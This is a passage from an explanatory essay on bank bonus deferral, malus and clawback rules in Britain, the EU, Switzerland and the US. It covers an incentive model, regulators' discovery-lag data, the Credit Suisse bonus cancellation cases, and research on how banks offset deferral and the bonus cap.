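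A bank can offset a minimum deferral period by shifting pay from bonus to salary. If the bank with the £49,000 package faced a five-year minimum, it could get the same effort as before from a bonus worth £29,000 and pay the other £20,000 as salary, which the manager keeps even if the bank fails. If the law made salary forfeitable too, the whole £49,000 would depend on the bank surviving to year five, and the incentive would be two-thirds stronger than before. The bank could no longer keep effort low by switching to salary. In the model, the socially desired effort could then be reached even when capital rules are weak, as long as the outside option is high enough.

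Such a rule is expensive, however, because the manager discounts future pay so heavily. The package would cost the bank about £171,000, before any extra pay for the additional effort, compared with £122,000 for the mixture of bonus and salary. The regulator also needs to know how quickly evidence arrives before it can choose the right period. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that British regulators had considered extending clawback to fixed pay because they were concerned that banks were writing contracts to get around the rules.

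### What the model leaves out

The economist Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden discussed an earlier draft of the paper at the London School of Economics in 2019. He praised it but objected that its manager chooses only how hard to work, whereas the rules are mainly about risk-taking. Anna's case supports this objection, since she may have worked very hard on her risky loans. Von Thadden also questioned whether a payment for the bank's survival is really a bonus, because banks usually tie bonuses to performance.

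The published paper has a partial answer. Suppose the manager chooses both the bank's average income and how much that income varies. Shareholders might pay after one year for a choice with low, volatile income, and after three years for one with high, steady income. A three-year minimum would then make only the riskier choice more expensive for shareholders. But if they would have paid sooner for the safer choice, the same minimum could push them toward the riskier one. A very long minimum still discourages whatever effort the manager finds burdensome.

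Von Thadden also asked what happens if Δr is zero. Under the formula, there is then no reason to pay before all the evidence is in, so the timing rule has no purpose, even though banks can still fail and their debt can still be underpriced. The same might be true of an AI research agent that has no preference for earlier reward. Von Thadden suggested that a positive Δr would be the manager's private information, so neither the bank nor the regulator would know what value to use.

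The model also assumes that the manager cares only about average payoffs, but real executives dislike risk. In PwC's *The Psychology of Incentives 2024* (2024), only 30 percent of executives chose a risky bonus over a guaranteed sum that was worth less on average. The share rose to 48 percent when PwC offered three gambles instead of one, which is closer to receiving a bonus every year. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, risk aversion would lead shareholders to spread payments over several dates, but a minimum deferral period would still act as a tax and could raise or lower effort.

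Von Thadden's broadest complaint was that models of this type predict almost nothing unless the economist adds strong assumptions, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. He asked whether their warning about regulators' limited knowledge meant that regulators should stay away from incentive pay. The published paper doesn't go that far, but it concludes that regulators who don't understand how evidence arrives may make things worse. Its most dependable result is therefore the qualitative one, that at some point a longer wait starts to reduce care. The four-year figure in the table depends on a constant failure rate and an assumed value for impatience.

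### From three years to seven, then four

Britain's first deferral rules, in force from 2010, set a minimum deferral period of three years. In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of members of both Houses, judged that two or three years was too short for serious problems to come to light. It declined to name one period for everyone but wanted regulators to be able to require up to ten years.

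In *Strengthening the alignment of risk and reward* (2014), the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained that they wanted a banker's pay to remain at risk across a typical business cycle. They put this at five to seven years in postwar Britain, though some cycles had lasted nine to eleven. Estimates for credit cycles ranged from eight to 20 years. Past bank failures gave no clear answer, because the key decisions had come anywhere from a few months to many years before the collapse. Some cases of misconduct suggested a period of ten or even 20 years.

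The regulators weighed these long periods against executives' impatience, citing a study in which financial executives discounted deferred pay at around 30 percent a year. They proposed deferring pay for seven years for senior managers, with nothing vesting before the third anniversary, and for five years for all other material risk takers. They didn't use a formula like the one above to balance the two.

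Banks replied that employees would value deferred money less and that employers would have to make up for it with more fixed pay. Former members of the Commission thought the periods might still be too short. The final rules, in the PRA and FCA's *Strengthening the alignment of risk and reward* (2015), kept seven years for senior managers but limited the five-year minimum to people who managed or supervised risk-taking. Others stayed at three to five years. A new European definition had greatly increased the number of material risk takers, and the regulators accepted that five years was too long for fairly junior staff with limited authority to commit the bank to risk.

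EU law later raised the lowest minimum from three years to four. By November 2024, the PRA and FCA wanted to shorten the longest periods. Their *CP16/24* (2024) reported complaints that seven years made it hard to recruit from abroad and from industries such as technology. The regulators also worried that long deferral had encouraged banks to pay more in salary, which banks can't reduce after a failure. The four-year minimum for everyone followed in October 2025.

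This matches the payout date in the worked example only by coincidence, and British deferred pay doesn't all arrive in year four. With equal yearly installments, a quarter of it vests after one year. The average of the table's measure, t·exp(−0.25t), is 1.22 for payments in years one to four, compared with 1.47 for a single payment in year four. It is 1.38 for the old senior manager schedule, which paid installments in years three to seven. Even with a fairly impatient manager, the old schedule produced more incentive per deferred pound than the new one because nothing vested in the first two years.

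The regulators had recognized in 2014 that how quickly awards vested mattered as well as the overall length of deferral. They noted that under a three-year schedule only a small part of most awards stayed unvested for the full three years, and that some banks already made senior executives wait five years for the entire deferred amount.

### How long banks took to discover bad decisions

The regulators supported the shorter periods with a new kind of evidence. The PRA used pay statements that large banks filed between 2018 and 2022 to measure the discovery lag, and found that 70 percent of bad outcomes had come to light within four years of the original decision or incident. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) added that fewer than half had emerged within three years. This counted against a three-year minimum, which one respondent to the consultation had proposed for everyone and another for staff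 below senior manager. However, a respondent had sent the PRA data on a selected set of firms, where many problems had tended to emerge within three years.

Banks had made under 50 percent of their discoveries by the end of year three and 70 percent by the end of year four, so more than 20 percent came in year four alone. That is about twice the share that a steady rate of discovery would predict. If banks had discovered about 26 percent of the remaining problems each year, they would also have reached 70 percent by the end of year four, but they would have found about 59 percent by the end of year three. A bank that held pay back for only three years would release it before the year-four discoveries.

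These numbers can go into the payout formula, although neither the PRA nor Hoffmann and colleagues did this. Let F(t) be the share of bad outcomes discovered by year t. If bad outcomes are rare, informativeness is roughly proportional to F(t), and the incentive per pound is proportional to F(t) × exp(−Δr·t). With Δr at 0.25, this product is 0.26 for a single payment after four years and at most 0.24 after three, so four years is better. At the steady discovery rate, three years would give 0.28 and be better than four, so the case for the extra year depends on discoveries being bunched.

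By the same calculation, the extra evidence from waiting seven years would not make up for the manager's impatience, even if every remaining problem surfaced by then. This remains true if Δr is 0.13, the value PwC's lower estimate suggests. Five years could still be better than four, but if Δr is 0.25, that would require about 90 percent of problems to surface by year five, and the regulators published no figure for that year. These comparisons concern the cheapest way for a bank to provide an incentive, and a regulator who wants more care than shareholders do might accept a higher cost.

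The PRA called the findings "indicative rather than definitive". Its staff had to match entries from two reports and make assumptions where information was incomplete. The regulators did not publish the number of cases, the size of the losses or a breakdown by type of problem. A small breach of internal limits may count as much as a decision that nearly ruined a bank. The bunching in year four might come partly from how banks dated the original incidents.

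A more serious gap is that the data contain only the problems that banks had discovered by the end of 2022. The five years of filings also cover less time than the shortest credit cycle the regulators had cited in 2014. The regulators' own example of a long lag was payment protection insurance, which British banks mis-sold to customers. Banks paid fines and compensation between 2011 and 2017 for mis-selling that had been under way at least a decade earlier.

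Missing cases of this kind could change the answer. If only half of all harm really surfaces within four years and three-quarters within seven, then with Δr at 0.13, a single payment after seven years would give slightly more incentive per pound than one after four.

Installments weaken the four-year rule further. If a bank awards a bonus soon after the decision, only a quarter of the deferred part is still unvested during year four, and none after that. On the PRA's figures, more than half of bad outcomes come to light when the bank can cancel at most a quarter of that deferred pay. But banks award bonuses at the end of the year, so deferral can run for almost five years after a decision made in January. They can also cut unvested awards from later years, even those unrelated to the failure, but only if the employee has stayed and kept earning bonuses.

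## Cancelling and recovering pay

Holding back part of a bonus protects a bank only if someone later decides to cancel that part. In Britain, that decision usually follows an investigation into who was responsible for a failure. In the United States, a listed company that corrects its accounts has to recover any excess bonus its executives received, whoever was to blame. At British banks, no senior manager lost anything in 80 percent of the cases where some employees lost deferred pay.

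### From a failed loan to a pay cut

Suppose Anna also earned bonuses of £300,000 in years two and three, and her bank deferred the British minimum each time. When her loans fail in the middle of year four, the bank could try to take three sums.

| Money | Amount | How the bank takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for year four, not yet awarded | Perhaps £300,000 | It awards less, or nothing |
| Unvested parts of the bonuses for years one to three | £270,000 | Malus |
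| Part of the year-one bonus already paid | £240,000 | Clawback |

The PRA expects each bank to have a procedure that names who reports possible cases, who escalates them and who decides them. Risk, compliance, internal audit, legal and human resources staff supply information. A case can arise even if the bank lost no money. If Anna had broken the bank's risk limits and a colleague had hedged the position in time, the PRA and FCA would still want the bank to consider cutting her pay. Otherwise, employees who took the same forbidden risk would be treated differently because of luck.

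Once the bank opens an investigation that could lead to a cut, it should freeze all of Anna's unvested awards, including those for other years. Without a freeze, £90,000 would vest at the end of year four, and the bank could then recover it only through clawback. The freeze lasts until the bank has made a decision and told her. The bank can release part of the money earlier if it is certain it won't need to cut that part. The PRA also wants banks, where possible, to tell employees the outcome when the investigation ends instead of waiting for the end of the year.

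The regulators relied on this power when they shortened deferral to four years. In its final policy, the PRA argued that banks could deal with late discoveries by freezing awards and by cutting awards from unrelated years. A freeze gives the bank more time to investigate a failure, but it preserves only awards that are still unvested when the investigation begins, so the bank still has to discover the failure before they vest.

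The bank then carries out an accountability review to identify who caused the failure and who should have been overseeing them, and a root cause analysis to find out what went wrong. Anna can give her side. The bank must also consider anyone who knew of the problem, or should have known, and did too little about it. That might include the manager who watched her lending grow or the risk officer whose checks missed the weak loans. The findings go to the board's risk committee and its remuneration committee, which oversees pay. If the failure was widespread, the bank can cut the bonus pool for a whole business unit or the entire firm.

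There is no formula for the size of the cut. The PRA lists factors for the bank to consider, including losses, fines, compensation to customers, damage to its reputation and disruption to its services. The bank may also take into account how close each person was to the failure. The full cost may not be known for years, so a bank that acts early should review its decision later and adjust the cut if necessary. It has to record how much each person lost for each incident.

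The bank can most easily cut the year-four bonus, because it has not yet awarded it. But a smaller bonus can look like the result of an ordinary bad year, so the PRA expects the bank to record what it would have paid without the cut, and to give Anna the amount and the reasons in writing. The bank can then take from the £270,000 of unvested awards, and finally from the £240,000 she already has.

### Why unpaid money is easier to cancel

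Anna's contract should tell her that her bonus is conditional and that the bank can reduce it. To apply malus, the bank doesn't pay. If she thinks the decision is wrong, she has to sue, and the bank keeps the money during the case.

With clawback, Anna already has the £240,000, has probably paid tax on it and may have spent much of the rest. If she refuses to return it, the bank has to sue her. To avoid the legal costs and publicity, it may settle or not ask for the money at all.

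Employees who doubt that the bank could recover money it has already paid will worry less about clawback than about malus. If Anna thinks the bank would succeed only one time in three, the threat of clawback on her £240,000 deters her about as much as the threat of losing £80,000 of unvested pay. Britain's long clawback period, which now lasts longer than deferral, is therefore a weak substitute for it.

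Recovery is harder still when the employee has left. The PRA asks banks to weigh all the relevant factors and decide whether recovery would be reasonable, but doesn't require them to pursue every former employee. Banks have to keep records of what they awarded to former staff in case they need to try to recover it.

### Credit Suisse's cancelled bonuses

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse came close to collapse in March 2023, and its rival UBS took it over with state support. Article 10a of the Swiss Banking Act allows the government to restrict bonuses at a systemically important bank that receives state aid. On 21 March the Federal Council (2023), Switzerland's government, announced a temporary freeze on Credit Suisse bonuses awarded for the years up to 2022 but not yet paid.

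Two weeks later, the government decided to make the cuts permanent. The executive board would lose all of its outstanding bonuses, managers one level down half, and those two levels down a quarter. About 1,000 people would lose a total of CHF 50–60 million, according to the government statement in Markets Media's *Swiss government cuts Credit Suisse bonuses*. The Federal Department of Finance gave those affected a hearing and issued the order on 23 May, according to its *FDF orders measures on remuneration at CS and UBS* (2023).

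The government was much more cautious about bonuses that Credit Suisse had already paid. The Federal Council told the bank only to examine whether it could recover them and to report back. According to Rotzinger (2026), in *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen*, Credit Suisse had paid out CHF 32 billion in bonuses in the ten years before its collapse, while losing CHF 3.2 billion overall. The cancelled awards came to less than 0.2 percent of those bonuses.

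Twelve of the managers who sued won the first round, which the Federal Administrative Court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025) summarises. The court treated the deferred bonuses as binding contractual claims, which the Swiss constitution protects as property, so only a clear and explicit law could justify taking them away. Article 10a allowed measures "for the duration" of the state aid, and the court read this as permission to suspend payment but not to cancel it. All the aid had ended by 11 August 2023, so on this reading the bonuses were due.

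In July 2025 the Federal Supreme Court kept the managers' payments frozen until it had ruled on the government's appeal, according to blue News' *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers* (2025).

The Supreme Court overturned the earlier judgment on 16 September 2026, and Corriere del Ticino's *La revoca dei bonus ai dirigenti di Credit Suisse è conforme* (2026) reports its reasoning. The judges decided that the phrase "for the duration" in the law limits when the government may act, not how long its measures last. They also held that the government's power to limit an employee's right to a bonus goes beyond delaying it. They noted that the government had told parliament when proposing the law that the measures could go as far as cancellation. The aim was to keep public money from paying for inappropriate bonuses, including unpaid ones for the earlier years when the need for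 a rescue was building up.

The dispute lasted almost three and a half years from the first freeze. The managers had to sue for the money, which remained unpaid even after they had won in the lower court. If Credit Suisse had already paid them, the government or UBS would have had to pursue about 1,000 people, who could have kept the money in the meantime.

Much of the argument was over whether the managers had already earned these bonuses. A commentary in Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) welcomed the Supreme Court's decision because a bonus is extra pay for special performance or good times, and a bank that needs rescuing has neither. The managers could answer that the awards were for earlier years and that their employer had guaranteed them. British regulators try to avoid this dispute by having banks state in the contract that a deferred award depends on later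 outcomes.

### Does someone have to be at fault?

The Swiss cuts did not depend on anyone's conduct. The finance ministry and UBS nevertheless argued that the managers were responsible for Credit Suisse's failure because they belonged to its three highest levels. The Federal Administrative Court replied that responsibility was irrelevant under Article 10a, and that neither party had shown that any of the twelve managers had caused excessive risks through their own wrongdoing. None of them had been on the executive board. The Supreme Court upheld the cuts and rejected the managers' argument that they were a punishment.

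British rules rely more on fault. They give three grounds for malus, the cancelling of unvested pay: misbehaviour or a material error by the employee, a material failure of risk management, and a material downturn in the performance of the bank or the business unit. Clawback, the recovery of pay already received, requires evidence of one of the first two, so a downturn alone does not justify it.

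This could make a £240,000 difference to Anna. If she told the bank's credit committee that she had tested the loans against a property slump when she hadn't, the bank would have grounds for clawback as well as malus. But if she had done the test and the committee had knowingly accepted a one-in-ten chance of a large loss, the bank would find it hard to justify taking back what it had paid her, even though the loans were just as bad.

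The main argument for requiring fault is that it ties the penalty to something employees can control. People who might lose their pay through bad luck will ask for more pay to compensate, or avoid risks the bank would like them to take. A bank that judges conduct can also penalise someone who broke the rules but happened to make money.

But fault is hard to prove in a large organisation. Anna can say the committee approved her loans, the committee can say it relied on her figures, and senior managers can say no one told them. The people judging the case work for the bank or sit on its board, and may be reluctant to blame executives they appointed. Managers might learn to avoid finding out about problems, which is presumably why the British test includes people who should have known.

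Rule 10D-1, the American rule on restatements, avoids most of these arguments because it applies regardless of fault. In the earlier example, even an innocent chief executive has to return the $800,000, but would never have received that money if the figures had been correct. The rule also gives executives a reason to make sure the accounts are right.

This makes it easier to defend than the Swiss measure, which took awards that no one had shown to be miscalculated. The Swiss government used seniority as a rough substitute for individual blame. This let the ministry deal with about 1,000 people in around ten weeks, but managers who had done nothing wrong lost the same share of their bonuses as any guilty colleagues at the same level.

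The American rule gives executives who would lose money in a restatement a reason to argue that an error is too small to correct. The SEC reduced this problem by covering "little r" restatements as well as large ones, but someone still has to decide that an error needs correcting.

Having to return the excess also does little to deter fraud. Suppose a dishonest chief executive inflates profits to get the extra $800,000, and there is a one-in-four chance that the company restates its accounts in time to recover it. If it does, the executive ends up with the same pay as an honest one. The executive keeps the money three times in four, so the fraud brings in $600,000 on average. To remove that gain, the company would have to take a further $2.4 million each time it caught the executive. Dismissal, prosecution or a fault-based rule that reaches the rest of the executive's pay might remove it,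 but recovery under Rule 10D-1 alone can't.

A company can combine the two approaches by first recovering any overpayment, regardless of who was at fault, and then investigating whether anyone should lose more.

### Who loses their pay

PRA staff looked at risk events that had led British banks to apply malus, which means cancelling deferred pay, to at least some employees. The PRA and FCA reported in 2024 that in 80 percent of these events, no one in a senior management function, a top role that requires the regulators' approval, had their pay reduced.

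Banks may have been right to spare senior managers in some of the 80 percent of cases where they did so, because a trader or salesperson may have deceived a competent manager. The regulators did not publish the number or size of the events, and the figure leaves out failures after which no one lost any deferred pay, so it can't show how often banks use malus overall. But banks already had guidance not to limit cuts to the people directly to blame, and the PRA found little evidence that they had consistently applied it to people further up the management chain.

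Under pressure to meet sales targets, branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for this over five years, but its top executives kept their awards until after September 2016, when authorities fined the bank $185 million and the scandal became national news. Within three weeks, the board cancelled $41 million of unvested shares held by the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network.

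The board then commissioned an investigation, and its independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017. They took back another $28 million from Stumpf, which the bank had paid him a year earlier, and cancelled $47 million of Tolstedt's share options. The bank had not yet handed over about four-fifths of the roughly $135 million that the two lost. The unwanted accounts had earned too little in fees to force a restatement, so a rule like 10D-1 would not have recovered any of the $135 million.

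Britain's PRA responded to the 80 percent finding by adopting a new rule, 11.4A, in October 2025. When something goes wrong, a bank now has to consider cutting the pay of material risk takers who could reasonably be held responsible because of their role or seniority. It also has to set criteria for doing so, such as whether a manager took adequate steps to control risks in the team. If Anna's bank cancels her awards, it should also consider the awards of the head of property lending and be able to explain its decision.

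A companion rule, 11.7, links senior managers' bonuses to how well they carry out their responsibilities, including urgent work the PRA has requested. A 2020 PRA evaluation had found that banks usually treated these responsibilities as one item among many in a manager's appraisal. Some respondents feared that the new rule would become a box-ticking exercise. The PRA kept the rule but simplified the paperwork.

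Much depends on what "consider" and "reasonable" mean in practice. Banks asked how far up the management chain a cut should go when the connection to the failure was unclear, or when events such as a market shock had contributed to it. The PRA declined to set a threshold, arguing that banks' businesses differ too much for a single standard. It also left banks to decide which incidents are serious enough for an accountability review. A board that doesn't want to penalise its executives can therefore comply by considering a cut and deciding against it, though it now has to apply criteria that the PRA can examine.

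It is too early to say whether the rule has changed anything. It applies to performance years beginning after 16 October 2025, so banks that use the calendar year will set their first full round of bonuses under it in early 2027.

### Companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily

Many American companies adopted clawback policies before the SEC required them, so researchers could compare these companies with ones that had not. Most of this research covers top executives at companies in general, not loan officers like Anna, and most of it examines whether the companies' accounts became more reliable.

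Clawbacks seemed at first to improve financial reporting. *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) compared changes at companies that adopted clawbacks with changes at similar companies that did not. After adoption, companies became less likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign of manipulation. Investors also responded more strongly to these companies' profit announcements, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

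Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015) found a less encouraging explanation for part of this improvement. An executive can raise reported profit by adjusting accruals, the accounting entries for income and costs not yet settled in cash. For example, a company might assume that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills. If the assumption is unreasonable, the company may later have to restate its accounts. The executive can also raise profit by cutting spending, such as research and development. This may harm the business, but the accounts are accurate, so the company won't have to restate them.

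*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, by Chan and colleagues, showed that companies with new clawbacks manipulated accruals less but cut real spending more, so the total amount of manipulation did not fall. Profits and share prices improved, but the gains reversed after about three years. The clawbacks made one method of inflating profit riskier for executives but did not remove their reason for inflating it.

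That substitution might even have left shareholders worse off. A company can correct an inflated estimate in a later year's accounts, but it can't easily make up for research it didn't do. A broader trigger would help only if someone could tell a harmful spending cut from a sensible one, which again raises the problem of proving fault.

Clawbacks may also affect how much risk a company takes. In *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, Babenko and colleagues found that companies became less risky after adopting clawbacks. That could be an improvement for a bank with Anna's loans, but a loss for a company that reduces risk by giving up worthwhile research.

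All three studies share the problem that the companies chose to adopt clawbacks. A board that decides to take its accounts more seriously might introduce a clawback, hire a stricter auditor and replace the finance director in the same year. Comparing similar companies reduces this problem but can't remove it, because researchers can't observe everything that made a board act.

Rule 10D-1 offers a better test because it required listed companies to adopt a policy by December 2023, whether or not they wanted one. Researchers can compare companies that already had a strict policy, for which the rule changed little, with those that had none. Early counts of companies that checked for overpayment do not show how much money companies recovered or whether executives have become more careful.

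## How banks adjusted to the rules

When British regulators lengthened the wait for some bankers' bonuses in 2016, banks raised those bankers' pay by about 3 percent more than their colleagues' pay. The EU's cap on bonuses, which began in 2014, did more to shrink the pay that banks could cancel, because banks responded by paying more in fixed allowances, which employees keep even if a loan or trade goes bad.

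### Ways to offset deferral

Anna's bank has to defer £120,000 of her £300,000 bonus. She would prefer to have the money now, and the bank doesn't want to lose her. The table shows how they, or a rival employer, could respond to the deferral.

| Adjustment | Who makes it | British rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more in total | Employer | Allowed |
| Pay more in salary and allowances, less in bonus | Employer | Allowed |
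| Defer no more than the legal minimum | Employer | Allowed |
| Replace awards lost by changing jobs | New employer | Allowed up to the amount lost, with deferral and clawback for at least as long; small banks are exempt |
| Hedge or insure deferred pay | Employee | Forbidden |

A larger bonus makes deferral more expensive for the bank but leaves Anna with at least as much to lose. Banks can also pay interest on deferred cash, or offer a retention award, which is a payment for staying until a set date. The PRA used to expect banks to notify it before making retention awards. It dropped this expectation in 2025 after some respondents complained that no other major regulator was so strict. Banks still have to disclose the awards in their pay statements.

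Moving pay from bonus to salary weakens deferral much more. If the bank changed Anna's £200,000 salary and £300,000 bonus to £335,000 and £165,000, her bonus would fall to 33 percent of the same total, and she would qualify for the exemption from deferral. The minimum clawback period would also fall from seven years to one. She would gain less from making bad loans, which is the PRA's reason for exempting people with small bonuses, but if her loans failed, the bank would have no deferred pay to cancel. The PRA refused requests from some respondents to raise the 33 percent limit to 40 percent or replace it with a flat £220,000.

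A buy-out could free Anna from malus, and she would have most to gain from moving if she suspected her loans were going bad. A new bank normally has to apply any cut the old bank would have made, but the PRA exempted small banks from its buy-out rules in 2023, and the FCA did the same in 2025. The rules also don't bind employers outside banking, so a technology company could pay her in cash on her first day.

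Anna could also hedge privately by betting that her bank's share price will fall, and the bank may struggle to see what she does in a personal account. The bet would offset losses on her deferred shares if the price fell, but it would not help if the bank cancelled the shares because of her loans (malus) while the price barely moved. For that she would need insurance against malus, and an insurer would worry that the cover gave her less reason to be careful. Banks' pay filings can't show how common hedging is because they list only what banks award.

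### The 2016 comparison

Most large British banks deferred bonuses for three years until the 2016 rules required seven years for senior managers and five for certain other senior staff. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, Ieva Sakalauskaite and Qun Harris of the Bank of England compared staff in these two groups with colleagues whose minimum stayed at three years. Their data came from pay reports that six large UK banks filed for 2014 to 2019. The deferral comparison covers 2014 to 2017 and leaves out one bank because the researchers couldn't follow its staff for the whole period.

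The method compares pay growth among people whose deferral period got longer with pay growth among people whose deferral period did not. If pay rose by 10 percent in the first group and 7 percent in the second, the estimated effect of longer deferral is 3 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if pay in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

The banks did not name their employees, so Sakalauskaite and Harris matched people from year to year by details such as job title, department and location. The reports also didn't show whom the new minimums covered. The economists inferred this from the reported deferral periods, classifying 607 material risk takers as affected and 1,121 as unaffected in 2016.

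Total pay rose by about 3.2 percent more for affected staff, or about £31,000 a year on the group's average 2015 pay of £963,000. The extra rise was 3.8 percent for people who moved to five-year deferral. The much smaller seven-year group showed no significant difference, partly because the economists limited the influence of very high earners by replacing the most extreme pay figures with less extreme ones. The difference was significant when they used the original figures.

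Fixed pay alone also rose 1.5 to 2 percent more for affected staff, so larger bonuses in a good year do not fully explain the result. But the ratio of bonus to fixed pay fell by about the same amount in both groups. Longer deferral therefore seems to have raised pay without causing the shift into salary that Hoffmann and colleagues' model predicts when the minimum deferral period is too long. The shift toward fixed pay that Sakalauskaite and Harris found came from the bonus cap.

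Part of the raise may have compensated bankers for waiting longer for their bonuses. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, a deferred pound is worth 92.5 pence today if the bank pays it in equal installments over three years, and 89 pence if it does so over five. Deferred bonuses made up about a quarter of total pay, so the longer wait cost these bankers just under 1 percent of their pay. From a similar calculation, Sakalauskaite and Harris concluded that the time value of money did not fully explain the raise, and suggested that staff also wanted compensation for having their money exposed to malus and share prices for longer. (They gave the loss of 3.5 pence for a move to seven years, but it matches a move from three years to five.)

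However, bankers may be much less patient than a 4 percent discount rate implies. At the 18 percent rate that executives reported in PwC's survey, lengthening the deferral from three years to five would cost them about 2.5 percent of total pay. Impatience alone could then account for most of the raise.

### Other explanations for the raise

The Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for particular parts of a bank, also began in 2016. Those executives may have wanted more pay for the added personal responsibility. But the regime applied to the seven-year group and not to the five-year group, whose pay also rose, so it can't be the whole explanation.

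Promotions are harder to rule out because the data do not record them. If many of the affected staff had just been promoted, their pay would have risen even without the rule change. Sakalauskaite and Harris looked for signs of promotions in fixed pay. In 2016, 75 percent of staff got a raise, compared with 79 percent the year before and 67 percent the year after, so there was no unusual wave of promotions. The average raise was larger, at 15 percent instead of 10. However, these figures combine affected and unaffected staff, so they are weak evidence about whether promotions were concentrated in one group.

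Pay might also grow faster for senior people every year, so the economists compared growth in 2016 with growth in 2015 and 2017. Total pay growth slowed by 2.4 percentage points for unaffected staff but only 0.6 points for affected staff, which suggests something specific happened in 2016. For the five-year group alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The most serious doubt comes from a narrower comparison. The main analysis assumed that anyone with a five-year deferral period in 2016 and no recorded period for 2014 had moved up to five years. When the economists kept only staff with a recorded three-year period in 2014, those who moved to five years gained between 1 and 2 percent more than those who stayed at three, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a more favorable test, people who had moved from three years to five by 2016 gained 6 to 9 percent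 more than those who had been at five in both years.

Some results also lost statistical significance when the economists left out one bank at a time. They thought some banks might have raised pay while others deferred less. It is reasonable to infer that pay rose by a few percent, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

### Deferring closer to the minimum

Many banks had been deferring slightly more than the law required, and in 2016 they cut back. For affected staff, the excess fell from 4.7 to 2.2 percent of the bonus, a drop of £12,500 on a £500,000 bonus. For the others, it fell from 4.5 to 3.5 percent. The true excess may have been larger, because the economists couldn't tell whether each person's minimum was 40 or 60 percent and assumed 60 percent for anyone who had at least that much deferred.

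Part of the cut was temporary. In 2017 the excess rose to 3.3 percent for affected staff, while it fell to 2.6 percent for the others. The drop was larger, and more of it lasted, among the senior managers who moved to seven years. Their excess fell from 12.8 percent in 2015 to 6.9 percent in 2016, then rose to 8.5 percent in 2017.

Even for these managers, deferring less offset only a small part of the longer wait. Banks deferred 64 percent of the managers' bonuses in 2016, down from 70 percent, while the minimum average wait for a deferred pound under the rules rose from two years to five.

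### The bonus cap and fixed allowances

The EU caps bonuses at 100 or 200 percent of fixed pay. A bank can comply by cutting bonuses or by raising fixed pay, and each extra pound of fixed pay allows up to two more pounds of bonus. *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union*, written before the cap took effect, predicted a significant increase in fixed pay. A financial industry association had sponsored an earlier version, which was a reason for caution, but this prediction was correct.

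For *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2019), Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner collected executives' pay terms by hand from the reports of 45 EU banks. They identified 24 executives, at nine banks, whose contracts in 2013 allowed bonuses of more than twice their fixed pay. The table gives this group's average pay before and after the cap.

| | 2010–2013 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | €1.56 million | €2.44 million |
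| Bonus awarded | €2.49 million | €1.70 million |
| Largest possible bonus | €6.77 million | €4.38 million |

Fixed pay rose much less, from €0.89 million to €0.97 million, for executives whose contracts already complied. Colonnello and colleagues also estimated affected executives' expected pay, based on how much of the maximum bonus executives usually received, and found no significant change. An executive who dislikes risk may even have preferred the new contract, since more of the pay was certain. The affected group was small, and its members worked at larger banks and earned far more than the comparison group, so the economists called their evidence suggestive. In the published version, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) again concluded that banks had made up for the cap by raising fixed pay.

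Sakalauskaite and Harris found the same pattern further down the hierarchy, among material risk takers in Britain. Most of the six banks used the 200 percent limit, and about 4 percent of staff were close to it, with bonuses above 175 percent of fixed pay. The next year, their fixed pay grew about 5 percentage points (about £22,000) more than that of colleagues with bonuses between 100 and 175 percent. Their total pay did not grow significantly faster or slower.

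Most of the extra money came as role-based allowances, which are fixed payments attached to a job. Banks can change them when the person moves to another role, and can leave them out when calculating pension contributions. The recipients' salaries grew no faster than their colleagues' salaries, so promotion is an unlikely explanation, since it would normally raise both salary and total pay.

The 24 executives' average bonus fell by almost a third, so their banks had less to take back after a failure. However, Colonnello and colleagues reported that the deferred and equity-linked proportions of these executives' pay both rose, partly because of how banks structured the new fixed allowances. An allowance paid in shares loses value when the share price falls, but European rules define fixed pay as non-revocable, so a bank can't cancel an executive's allowance for misconduct.

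Britain opposed the cap during the EU negotiations because of this risk, and the PRA and FCA cited the same concern when they removed it in 2023. In *Study on Europe's top bankers*, Koetter called for abolishing the cap and for banks to publish more about pay below board level.

### Will shorter deferral bring bonuses back?

According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and PRA joint policy reform for banks, building societies* (2025), the regulators hope that the shorter deferral periods introduced in October 2025 will reverse the drift toward fixed pay. If employees value deferred bonuses more, banks may pay a larger share of compensation that way, and more pay would then be subject to malus and clawback. The PRA said only that this "could" happen and gave no estimate. It added that lower fixed costs would help banks absorb losses in a downturn.

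The 2016 evidence gives little support to this argument. When deferral became longer, the balance between bonus and fixed pay changed no more for affected staff than for others, so there is no strong reason to expect shorter deferral to shift pay back toward bonuses. The bonus cap did change the balance, and removing the cap is therefore more likely to restore larger bonuses.

The *October 2025 UK Bankers Remuneration Rules Update* from ISS, which advises investors on shareholder votes, reports that large listed British banks proposed a much higher proportion of variable pay for board executives in 2025. They made these proposals after the bonus cap was removed but before regulators shortened deferral periods.

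Bonuses would also have to be much larger to keep as much money at risk as before. Under the old rules, a senior manager with a £1 million bonus still had £600,000 unvested after two years. Under the new minimum, it would take a £2.22 million bonus to leave that much unvested. Clawback supports the regulators' argument better, because every pound moved from salary to bonus becomes recoverable for at least seven years, though clawback is hard to enforce.

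Pay figures for 2026 can't settle the question yet, because banks that use the calendar year will award their 2026 bonuses in early 2027. Some banks may already have applied the shorter schedule to their 2025 bonuses, as the regulators allowed, but any growth in those bonuses could just as easily be due to the end of the cap.

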